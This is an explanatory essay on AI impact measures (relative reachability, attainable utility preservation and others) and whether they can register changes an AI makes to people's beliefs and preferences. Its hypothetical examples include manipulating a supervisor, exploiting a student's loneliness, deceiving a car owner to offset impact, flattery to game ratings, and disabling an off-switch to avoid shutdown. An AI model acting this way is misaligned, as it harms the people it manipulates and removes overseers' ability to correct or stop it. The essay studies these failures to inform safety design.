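# Whether impact measures for AI can account for changes to human preferences and capabilities

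## What an impact measure is and how an AI can change a person

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world. Designers use the score as a penalty, so the AI earns credit for doing its task and loses credit for changing the world more than the task requires. Researchers in AI safety have worked on such rules since the mid-2010s, mostly with household objects and small simulated worlds in mind. But an AI can also change people, since a conversation, a recommendation or a film can alter what someone believes, wants and is able to do. It is far from obvious that an impact penalty can detect these changes, or separate the welcome ones from the rest.

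### Why penalise impact

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot gets credit only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going around takes longer. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but she would have to do the same for short-circuited sockets, damaged walls and every other kind of damage the robot might do, and she is unlikely to think of them all. With a general penalty on change, she wouldn't need to list them. Amodei and colleagues also expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, because the present state of a room or a society partly reflects what people have wanted.

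The list of side effects a designer must rule out also grows with the power of the system. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out that an AI could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, or the goal of destroying a patient's cancer cells by killing her. Their examples of clauses a designer would need to add include "don't kill anyone", and they already cover effects on people's minds, such as a loss of happiness, perceived liberty or free will.

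Impact may also be easier to agree about than value. Two people who disagree about whether an invasion was good can agree that it changed a great deal. Naiff and Goel (2023) make this point in *Low-impact agency* and suggest a cautious rule for combining opinions, which counts an act as high-impact if it is high-impact for anyone. Mistakes on the cautious side make an AI somewhat less useful but do little other harm.

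Researchers disagree about how far an impact measure can get without a theory of what people value. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed several impact measures, described the work on the podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment", but she doubted that any measure could be both useful and neutral about values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters if the water was special and somebody needed it, but not if it was ordinary, and only information about human preferences distinguishes the two cases.

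### The general form

Research on impact measures uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot, the box and the vase. An action is something the system can do in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward is a number the system receives after an action. Because the same action can have different outcomes, the system compares policies by expected value, which is the average of the possible total rewards, each weighted by its probability.

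Armstrong and Levinstein write the goal of a low-impact AI as

U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI does the task, R is a penalty that rises with the AI's impact, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is a scaling factor that sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task score. The AI maximises U. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula with the vase example.

| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 0.1 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 20 |
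|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the vase | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | −90 |
| Go round it | 9 | 0.5 | 8.95 | 8.5 | −1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With μ at 0.1 the robot breaks the vase, with μ at 1 it goes round, and with μ at 20 it never moves.

Armstrong and Levinstein cap u but not R. Without the cap, an AI that earned a point for every paperclip could offset any amount of damage by producing enough paperclips. If u can never exceed 10, no plan with a μR above 10 can score higher than doing nothing. They also want a score near the cap to be fairly easy to reach, so that the AI has little to gain from extreme measures.

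A penalty of this kind is more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking the vase with making an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. Under a penalty, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shorter walk doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

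The AI's behavior then depends on the value of μ. The obvious procedure is to start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step down might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In some cases no value may be safe, because people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, and this could affect economic policy, philosophy and the later development of AI.

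### Three baselines

Measuring change requires a point of comparison, so Krakovna and colleagues split a penalty into two parts. The baseline is the situation that serves as the point of comparison for the AI's effects, and the deviation measure is the formula for the distance between that situation and what happens. The formula may compare states of the world or, as in attainable utility preservation, the AI's own ability to reach various goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field in terms of a baseline, often inaction, and a penalty for departing from it.

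The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began. This baseline fails when something other than the AI changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, the world can no longer return to its starting state, so an agent with this baseline has an incentive to push the dish off the belt. They call this behaviour interference.

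Inaction from the beginning avoids that problem. Its baseline is the world as it would be by now if the AI had followed the null policy, under which it takes no action. Armstrong and Levinstein use a close relative, the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. The customer eats in that world too, so the AI incurs no penalty for the meal. But this baseline causes trouble when the AI's task is to prevent something. In another of the simulated worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the world of inaction, so the rescued vase is a deviation, and the measure keeps penalising the agent for it. The agent's best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

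The baseline that Krakovna and colleagues call stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing from that step onward, given everything the AI has already done. The AI is penalized once for each change, at the time it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chooses this baseline over the starting state for that reason, and because it does not penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. However, the baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating the future with and without the action and comparing how the two unfold.

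Both inaction baselines rely on "doing nothing" being harmless and well defined, which is not always true. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops moving while carrying a heavy box, and Naiff and Goel describe a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend.

### Four changes in a person

Early work did not settle whether an impact measure should count the effects of an AI's words. Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that systems which only output recommendations had relatively limited potential for harm, compared with machines that control industrial processes. Armstrong and Levinstein were more worried. A useful AI has to tell people something, and a useful message changes the world, so they considered leaving the message out of the penalty. Their proposal compares the world in which the AI sends a given message with a world in which the AI is off and a random device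 produces the same message by chance. The penalty then covers every other route of influence, but not the content of the message. They acknowledged that the message could still be very dangerous.

A message can change at least four things about its reader: her beliefs, preferences, motivation and capabilities. Beliefs are what she takes to be true. Preferences are how she ranks outcomes, and the more lasting and general ones are usually called values. Motivation is what moves her to act at a given time, which may differ from what she values on reflection. For example, a smoker can sincerely prefer to quit and still smoke. Capabilities are what she can bring about through skill, knowledge, resources and freedom of action.

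Papers group these in different ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, and its review criteria separate distorted beliefs about reality from distorted value judgments. A chatbot endorsing a conspiracy theory is an example of the first, and a chatbot telling a user what she ought to prioritise, when it could have helped her work that out, is an example of the second. This distinction matters for impact measures because a formula might detect one kind of change and miss another.

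One harmless output can change a person's beliefs, preferences, motivation and capabilities. Suppose a student asks an assistant to teach her some philosophy, and it accurately explains an argument against eating factory-farmed meat, along with the main objections. She learns new facts about farming, which changes her beliefs. She comes to rank a meal without meat above one with it, which is a new preference. At lunch the next day, the thought of the argument motivates her to put a burger back. A week later, tired and in a hurry, she may order one while still thinking it the worse choice, in which case her motivation has changed but her preference has not. She has also learned to find the unstated premise in an argument, a capability she can use on any subject and on the assistant's later claims.

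Lessons like this one seem to change behaviour, at least when humans teach them. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to material on the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion group. Daily Nous reports in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* that, among students who studied the ethics of eating meat, meat's share of meal plan spending fell from 52% to 45%, with no sign of a rebound over the two months of data.

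Even with purchase records, the people who ran the study could not agree whether the class had worked through reasons, feelings or example. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence most (classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned that they were vegetarian), then the emotional effect of the video, and rational argument least. His two co-authors gave argument a larger role. Strohminger, an outside researcher, could not rule out an unknown confounder and thought that another nudge might reverse the effect. An AI using an impact measure that treated those routes differently would have to tell them apart during a conversation.

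### The dilemma

Suppose first that the penalty excludes changes in people, and that the same assistant's task score depends on how highly the student rates the lesson. Persuading her that she has understood may be easier than getting her to understand, and flattering her may be easier still. Neither breaks a vase, so R stays at zero and the manipulation goes unpenalized. Manipulation here means influence that is objectionable because of how it works.

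If the penalty counts every change in the student, it discourages teaching, advice and art, since these are largely meant to change people. Each baseline also creates a problem. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty covers even what she learns from a library book, so the assistant does better by keeping the book from her. If the baseline is inaction from the beginning, the assistant has a reason to collect its reward for the lesson and then make her forget it. Inaction from the present step removes that incentive, but the largest effects of a philosophy lesson may come years later, in a change of degree or career, and the assistant would have to simulate her life with and without the lesson to penalize them. The argument that random change is usually for the worse offers little help, because a lesson isn't random and the student asked for it.

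Carroll and colleagues reached a similar result formally. When they required an AI to let a person's cognitive state develop exactly as it would have without the AI, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. Their definition of influence covers both teaching someone a complex concept and manipulating their preferences.

As in the omelette example, the task reward could offset the penalty for the intended change. This works for the part of the lesson that somebody wrote into the task. The student's new taste in lunches was not in the task, so it would still count as a side effect, whether or not she is glad of it. A reward for changing beliefs would also be the same whether the assistant used a good argument or a bad one. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible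 preference change and from manipulation. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, calls for AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. A score that measures only the size of a change cannot meet both demands by itself, because a legitimate change can be as large as an illegitimate one.

Between the extremes, reducing harm also means giving less help, even where the harm is easy to define. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on language models did one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty on the harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Unlike that penalty, a penalty on change in a person has no specific harm to target.

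Changes to a person are also hard to measure. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says that existing impact measures are limited to fairly simple settings, such as the checkerboard simulations called gridworlds that Krakovna and colleagues used for their tests, because the measures need to observe the state of the world. Nobody can observe a student's preferences directly. And if Krakovna is right that a useful measure has to draw on human preferences to decide which changes matter, an assistant that alters those preferences also alters the standard by which its impact is judged.

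## Penalties on changes to the state of the world

Early impact measures score changes in the state of the world. A person's mind is part of the world, so in principle such a measure covers it, but every formula depends on a description of the world that someone has to write. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives a very general measure, a distance between any two outcomes of the AI's choices. If the model describes the world as atoms, moving them adds to the distance, so a religious conversion would score lower than carrying a chair upstairs. A coarser model counts changes in whatever variables it contains.

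### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the probability distribution over possible worlds given X, the event that the AI turns on, with the distribution given ¬X, the event that it stays off. To give ¬X some probability, they imagine the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Comparing the two worlds particle by particle would be useless, because every act moves particles and the differences compound over time. Differences such as a slight leftward shift in the US president's atoms hardly matter.

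Their first remedy, which they call "twenty billion questions", is a very long list of coarse variables. Examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on every variable count as the same world. If V(w) is the list of readings in world w, the penalty is

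R = max over w of |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|

R is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of readings. The variables don't need to matter in themselves, because an AI that was taking over the world's resources would disturb many of them, and the penalty should stop it early.

Suppose the student from the philosophy lesson stops eating meat. The air pressure in Dhaka and the other variables on the list stay the same, so R is practically zero. A designer could add variables that track people, such as national meat sales, and these would change if an assistant taught the same lesson to 50 million students. A change in one student would still be too small to detect, because coarse variables are meant to ignore small changes.

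As written, the formula might miss even mass persuasion. With billions of variables, there are more combinations of readings than particles in the reachable universe, so each combination normally has a minute probability. R can never exceed the largest of these probabilities, so it would stay minute even if an assistant moved a whole country from one wide spread of opinions to a different but equally wide one. R becomes large only when the AI makes one particular future likely, or rules out one that was likely before. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work. A version that added up the differences over all combinations would register the shift in opinion.

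They also raise a problem that is relevant to assistants with many users. A series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none does alone. Making each AI indifferent to what the others do would deal with this, but they call that a patch for one issue.

### The breakfast and the election

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that has a large effect by changing one person's choice. On the day of a very close election, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. Partly because he has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins as a result. They don't consider this a high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. They therefore look only at changes that are predictable before the AI acts. If Alice's chance of winning is about 50% with or without the AI, the difference in probability is about zero,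 whoever wins.

The AI makes these predictions itself, so the penalty depends on how well it models the voter. If it can predict that apricots will raise Alice's chances from 50% to 80% (an invented figure), the same breakfast has a large predictable effect. Armstrong and Levinstein see this dependence as an advantage because it helps to separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones. Their rule would penalise a planned campaign of persuasion, but not a recommendation system that changed millions of people's tastes in ways it had never modelled.

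Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP (2021) and has compiled test cases for impact measures, is unsure about the breakfast example. An AI allowed to decide many close calls could influence many important outcomes without any single effect counting as high-impact. In Filan's version of the example, the voter would prefer biscuits but would have eaten apricots anyway, and he expects most impact measures to lead the AI to serve apricots.

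### Utility functions and traces

Armstrong and Levinstein's second measure uses a large set of utility functions, formulas that each give every possible world a score:

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is any utility function in the set, E(u′) is its expected score, and S is any collection of other facts about the world. R is therefore the largest difference that having the AI on makes to the expected score of any function in the set. They suggest having an AI choose the set so that it probably contains whatever humans care about or might come to care about, without anyone having to say which function is the right one.

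This measure can register a change of mind that has no outward consequences. If one of the functions scores a world higher when the student keeps her old tastes, her conversion raises R. If the designers fix the set of functions in advance, the AI can't lower the penalty by making her approve of the change. However, the formula uses an absolute value, so the penalty is the same whether a function scores the conversion as a gain or a loss. It also uses a maximum, so a single function that depends almost entirely on her lunch could determine the whole penalty.

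A third measure equates impact with detectability. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and of whom no record remains probably had very little impact on the present. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who examines the world, perhaps 50 years later, to work out whether anyone ever turned the AI on. With all the data the reasoner might always succeed, so they measure the proportion ρ of the data, sampled at random, that the reasoner needs before the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. A higher ρ means a lower impact, so the penalty would have to fall as ρ rises.

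This measure depends on how far a change in someone's mind spreads and hardly at all on how deep the change is. If the student loses her faith and tells nobody, the change leaves few traces, and the reasoner may need nearly all the data to detect the AI. If she founds a movement, a small sample is enough. A conversation that ruined one isolated person's life could therefore score about the same as no conversation.

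For messages, Armstrong and Levinstein also propose comparing a world in which the AI is on with one in which it stays off and a human or a simpler chatbot answers in its place. A coherent message then no longer shows that the AI was on. The low-impact AI has a reason to imitate this stand-in perfectly and do nothing more. To get better advice from it, the designers exempt a later announcement from the penalty. For stock tips, they might check after a year whether their fortune has grown tenfold and, if so, announce that the advice was good. The world in which the AI advised them must then resemble one in which they got rich on a lucky tip.

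For the student, the baseline would be an ordinary tutor's lesson that she later called good. This seems closer to what people want from a teacher than a baseline of silence, because the normal effects of a good lesson would incur no penalty. But students may also call a lesson good when the tutor merely flattered them.

### Relative reachability

The measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 scores lost options. Its first step is to define how easily the AI can get from state x to state y:

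Reach(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the AI can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, reachability depends only on whether the AI can ever reach the state.

The simplest penalty would be 1 − Reach(current state; baseline state), but any irreversible act brings this to its maximum of 1. After breaking one vase, the AI would have no reason to spare ninety-nine others. Relative reachability instead takes an average over all possible states s:

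d = average over s of max(Reach(baseline; s) − Reach(current; s), 0)

For each state, the formula subtracts the state's current reachability from its reachability under the baseline. Negative results count as zero, so the AI is penalized for removing options but not for adding them.

The table applies the formula to an invented case in which one conversation with the AI turns the student against meat. The baseline is that the conversation never happens. Whether the AI can restore her old state of mind depends on how the designer describes her and on how persuasive the AI is.

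| What the description records | Can the assistant talk her back? | Penalty if γ = 0.9 | Penalty if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her mind | Makes no difference | 0 | 0 |
| Whether she prefers to eat meat | Yes, in one conversation | 0.05 | 0 |
| Whether she prefers to eat meat | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Her preference, and whether she has heard the argument | Yes, but she remembers the argument | 0.33 | 0.33 |

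If the description records only the student's preference, a more persuasive assistant receives a smaller penalty for the same lesson. The penalty depends on which states the AI could still bring about, and an AI that can talk anyone into or out of anything can restore almost any preference. The formula also counts only losses of reachability, so it adds no penalty if the student becomes more suggestible, which lets the AI reach more states than before. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that penalises gains, but they note that it can hinder desirable change more than the losses-only version does.

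Once the description includes her memory, the lesson is irreversible, because she would still remember the argument even if she went back to eating meat. The same is true of almost anything people learn. Suppose that γ is 1, that the description consists of independent yes-or-no features, and that the AI could reach every combination of them beforehand. A permanent change to any one feature then puts half of all states out of reach, so telling someone how a film ends would be penalized as much as breaking a vase.

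Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. They acknowledge that exact computation is not feasible beyond gridworlds, because it requires the reachability between every pair of states. Even twenty yes-or-no opinions can combine into about a million states of mind, which form about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a smaller set of representative states, but someone would have to decide which states of mind are representative.

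### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter, namely that people may want the AI to do something else afterwards in the same surroundings. An AI that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it later. They therefore give the AI an extra reward for its ability to do a possible later task:

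extra reward = β · D · Σ F(i) · V(i, s)

F(i) is the probability of task i, and every possible state is equally likely to be the goal. V(i, s) is the reachability of task i's goal from the current state s. The factor β sets the weight given to later tasks, and D is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ otherwise.

By this definition, a change in a person is damage if it makes the AI's later tasks harder. A student's refusal to speak to the assistant again would count as damage. If she instead became easy to lead, the change would count as an improvement because the assistant could get her into more states, and the extra reward would encourage the assistant to cause that change.

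Their preferred version removes that encouragement. It adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the null policy up to now and then attempts the same later task. The AI receives the reward for a task only when both it and the reference agent have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, where the same action always has the same result, the value of a task is the lower of the two agents' reachabilities, and the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. The assistant is neither rewarded nor penalized for making the student more pliable.

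An AI's effects on people are hard to isolate because people are not deterministic. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who knocks over a vase 10% of the time when walking into a room. The AI shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. To do both, it would need to compare its effects with what the person was about to do on that occasion. A programmer can replay the same random events in a simulation, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this elsewhere. Similarly, an assistant could judge whether it changed the student's mind only if it knew whether she was about to change it anyway.

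### Interference and clinginess

Krakovna and colleagues also define interference formally. Under their definition, an AI has an incentive to interfere if some policy scores higher than the null policy when the task reward is removed and only the impact term remains. The agent in the sushi restaurant had this incentive, because a meal that someone eats is no longer available for anything else. People also close off options whenever they accept a job, make a promise or make up their minds, so an agent rewarded for keeping options open would have a reason to keep people undecided.

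Alexander Turner, another designer of impact measures, calls an agent clingy if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops people from causing them. An inaction baseline fixes this when people act independently of the AI, as it did with the sushi, but the problem is harder to fix when they act because of something the AI did. Turner lists several ways an agent could cause a forest fire: lighting it, deliberately persuading someone to light it, accidentally inciting someone to light it, and setting off a longer chain of events that ends with someone lighting it. If the penalty covers everything people do in response to the AI, the AI has a reason to restrict them beforehand, but if it covers none of their responses, the AI can avoid the penalty by threatening or persuading people into doing the damage.

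Krakovna was less sure that the first option leads to restricting people, since restricting them is also a large effect, and the AI might avoid influencing them instead. Turner came to doubt that a concise formula could distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which that person decides to break it, unless the formula included judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

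Two of Filan's test cases cover both sides of this trade-off. In one, the AI expects its supervisor to assign a task tomorrow that would radically change the world, and it could manipulate her this evening into asking for a laid table instead. An impact penalty gives it a reason to do so. Filan thought every published method would fail this test in its default form, although he later withdrew an argument he had given about measures with a stepwise baseline. In the other, the AI would score highest if tiny robots ate the world, and it could talk people into building them. Filan believed the published methods would all make the AI choose its second-best option, a tasty sandwich.

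### Offsetting

An AI can also offset its effects by deceiving someone. In another of Filan's cases, an AI paints a car pink at the owner's request. The owner would normally notice, be pleased and post about it online, which would change many computers and many people's mental states in ways that are hard to reverse. If the baseline is a world in which the AI was never active, the AI gets a smaller penalty if it tricks the owner into not noticing the new colour, which leaves the owner with a false belief.

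Some offsetting is desirable, however. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so it should close the door behind it. A stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door and gives it no reason to close the door afterwards. A tutor's actions often need similar follow-up. For example, a simplified explanation may leave the student with a misconception, and a stepwise baseline would give the tutor no incentive to correct it later.

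To keep the good kind of offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues return to inaction from the beginning as the baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent the bad kind. The AI would keep earning reward for as long as the result of the task lasted, so it would lose reward by undoing it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) identify three drawbacks in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the AI to ignore harm that follows from the finished task. Many tasks, surely including tutoring, have no clear end. An AI that keeps earning reward after its work is done also has a reason to resist being shut down.

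Their own proposal uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The AI may not undo anything that the completed task causes, but it may undo the other effects of its actions. If the task was to teach the student an argument, and the lesson changed her taste in lunches, the assistant would have to leave her new taste alone. This works only if the task has a definite goal and somebody can draw the graph.

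### The bucket of water

All these formulas depend on choices about which variables, states or tasks to include. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) uses the bucket of water that Krakovna cited to argue that making these choices for any measure requires some information about human preferences. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and if it takes the fastest route, it will kick the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can reverse the spill by refilling the bucket. If they care about the salts, perhaps because the mixture was prepared for an industrial process, reversing the spill takes a lot of work. If they care about the exact molecules, perhaps because the water was the last bath of somebody's late husband, reversing it is impossible.

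The robot can't solve the problem by avoiding the bucket, because almost every action is irreversible by some standard, and a robot that avoided everything that might matter to someone would never move. One reply is that a measure that averaged over many goals could penalise the loss of a special salt mixture more without knowing anyone's preferences, because the mixture costs more to replace and so its loss would hinder more goals. This may work for the industrial mixture, but the husband's bathwater is useless for nearly every goal except his widow's.

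A person who has changed her mind and changed it back is like the refilled bucket. She is back where she started if all that matters is how she votes, but she can't get back there if it matters that she never doubted. She also has her own opinion about which standard to apply, and the AI may have changed that opinion too.

Krakovna accepts the argument but doesn't think it defeats impact measures. A measure may use some information about preferences, as long as it needs less than an AI that must learn human values in full. The weight of the penalty can reflect the importance of the task, so a robot on its way to put out a fire may kick the bucket. Weights on states can reflect the importance of the water, and an AI might infer some of these from how people have arranged their surroundings. On AXRP she said she was not certain this would be easier than learning values in general. She also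 thought a separate impact term might make the AI's reward easier for people to interpret.

Armstrong agrees that partial information could be enough, since he too thinks people can agree about impact without sharing values. That agreement is less useful for changes of mind. A devout parent and an atheist teacher may both call a child's loss of faith a huge change, and a penalty based on their agreement would stop the AI from causing it, even though one of them might welcome it. Inferring preferences from surroundings is also harder here, since people arrange their rooms to suit themselves but mostly don't choose their beliefs and tastes that way.

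### Good changes and late ones

Lindner and colleagues show how penalizing only the size of a change can make things worse. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and earns reward for output, minus a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the weight of the penalty doesn't solve this, because the AI will shut the plant down if the weight is high and still risks a toxic release if it is low. Similarly, an AI tutor penalized for the number of beliefs it changes would teach a student one false rule rather than twenty true facts if either would get her through a test. A penalty on size also discourages unexpected improvements. If the AI running the plant found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, it would have a reason not to use it, and the tutor would have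 a reason not to make a shy student more confident.

A further problem is that the simulations meant to catch late effects assume that the AI does nothing after the action. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI that jumps in such a simulation can't prepare to land. Similarly, if an AI tutor explained a bad argument to refute it, the simulation would leave out the refutation, and the measure would penalize the tutor for leaving the student convinced. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating what the AI would really go on to do.

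Lindner and colleagues also worry that no weight for the penalty works well when an AI's surroundings react strongly to its ordinary actions, because every action then leads to a very different future. The problem gets worse as the AI gets better at predicting consequences. For example, a chatbot's ordinary action is talking, and a chance remark can sometimes change someone's life. They favour going back to Armstrong and Levinstein's probabilities, which average over outside disturbances, instead of comparing with one simulated future. In 2021 they knew of no measure that had put this idea into practice.

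They also suggest that instead of being penalized for a high impact score, the AI could ask its designer for feedback. When the change is in the student's mind, though, the designer is probably the wrong person to ask. The assistant could ask the student before the lesson, when she doesn't yet know the argument, or afterwards, when the argument may already have changed what she wants.

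## Penalties on the AI's own power

A measure based on states of the world can't count a change in the student's mind without a description of that mind. Another group of penalties avoids this by measuring what the AI can do instead. If an assistant can do about as much after a lesson as before, the penalty is small, whatever the lesson did to the student's opinions. Proponents hope that an AI that gains no power can't do much harm, even if nobody has told it what people value.

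### Empowerment

Amodei and colleagues suggested an early version of such a penalty in 2016. They wanted an agent to avoid both side effects and positions from which it could easily cause them, so they proposed penalising empowerment, which designers often reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) defines empowerment as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future state. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another. If an agent has eight possible actions and each reliably leads to a different state, its empowerment is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no choices pick out one of eight possibilities. If all eight lead to the same state, its empowerment is zero.

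Unlike relative reachability, a penalty on the assistant's empowerment would discourage it from making a student so suggestible that each of its remarks produced a different, predictable response. But empowerment measures how many distinct futures an agent can reliably choose between, not how much those futures differ. An assistant that can only send or withhold a single message has at most one bit of empowerment, whether the message is a recipe or a call to riot.

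Krakovna and colleagues considered a penalty on reductions in empowerment and concluded that it would miss some side effects. For example, an assistant that replaced one of the student's opinions with another might still have as many futures to choose from as before. They also expected an agent that maximised its empowerment to interfere with other people's activities.

### Attainable utility preservation

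Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, rejected empowerment because it depends too much on how a designer encodes the agent's actions. Their own method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, which they call auxiliary goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

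Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task reward, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so the penalty is a proportion of what the agent could already achieve.

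The auxiliary goals don't have to be goals that anybody has, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reason that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to be correlated. If a factory robot breaks a machine that can make many kinds of widget, it hinders every goal that involves any of those widgets, probably including the goal its designers should have given it. A robot that stays able to pursue random goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one once the designers correct their mistake. This argument concerns only the robot's abilities, and people appear in the test gridworlds only as moving obstacles.

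Relative reachability is a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to reach a particular state and only losses are penalized. AUP normally penalizes gains as well. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent whose designers are about to switch it off. If it hides in the factory, it can achieve far more than it could after a shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to this gain.

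The table applies the formula to an invented case. An assistant earns a task reward of 0.5 if a student signs a petition against factory farming, and it has only one conversation to influence her. It can present an argument that convinces her, or exploit her loneliness until she will do whatever it asks, including signing. The weight λ is 1.

| | Do nothing | Present the argument | Win an obedient helper |
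|---|---|---|---|
| Value for "answer many questions" | 10 | 9.9 | 12 |
| Value for "get a parcel across town" | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Value for "stay switched on" | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 14 |
| Penalty divided by scale | 0 | 0.005 | 0.7 |
| Task reward minus penalty | 0 | 0.495 | −0.2 |

The assistant presents the argument and leaves her loneliness alone, which seems right. But changing her mind adds almost nothing to its penalty because her views on farming have little to do with parcels or power switches, so the middle column would be the same if the argument were a lie.

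An auxiliary goal about her lunches might not help, because an assistant persuasive enough to reverse the change would still receive a penalty close to zero, as it would under relative reachability.

### Persuasion that the baseline already includes

The last column depends on the assumption that the assistant has only one chance to recruit her. If it could recruit her at any time, Q_i(s, ∅) would be almost as high as the value after recruiting her, because an assistant that does nothing for one step can still recruit her at the next.

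Turner and colleagues describe the same problem in an example where an agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a point for every step the agent stays on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points, while waiting a step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore 1, although staying on is worth about 250 points more than shutting down.

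Their remedy is to simulate a longer stretch of inaction after each option and then compare what the agent could achieve. By then the agent that waited has shut down, so avoiding shutdown incurs a large penalty. This should also work for an assistant that talks its supervisor out of switching it off. It protects a student much less if she will be just as easy to recruit next week, because an assistant that waited a week could still recruit her. An AI that is already more persuasive therefore appears to gain less power by persuading someone.

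### From the AI's power to ours

Turner's broader case for AUP starts from a definition of impact. He argues that an event matters to someone to the extent that it changes her ability to get what she wants. It is a catastrophe for her if it destroys that ability, and an objective catastrophe if it destroys the ability of many agents with different goals, as an asteroid strike would.

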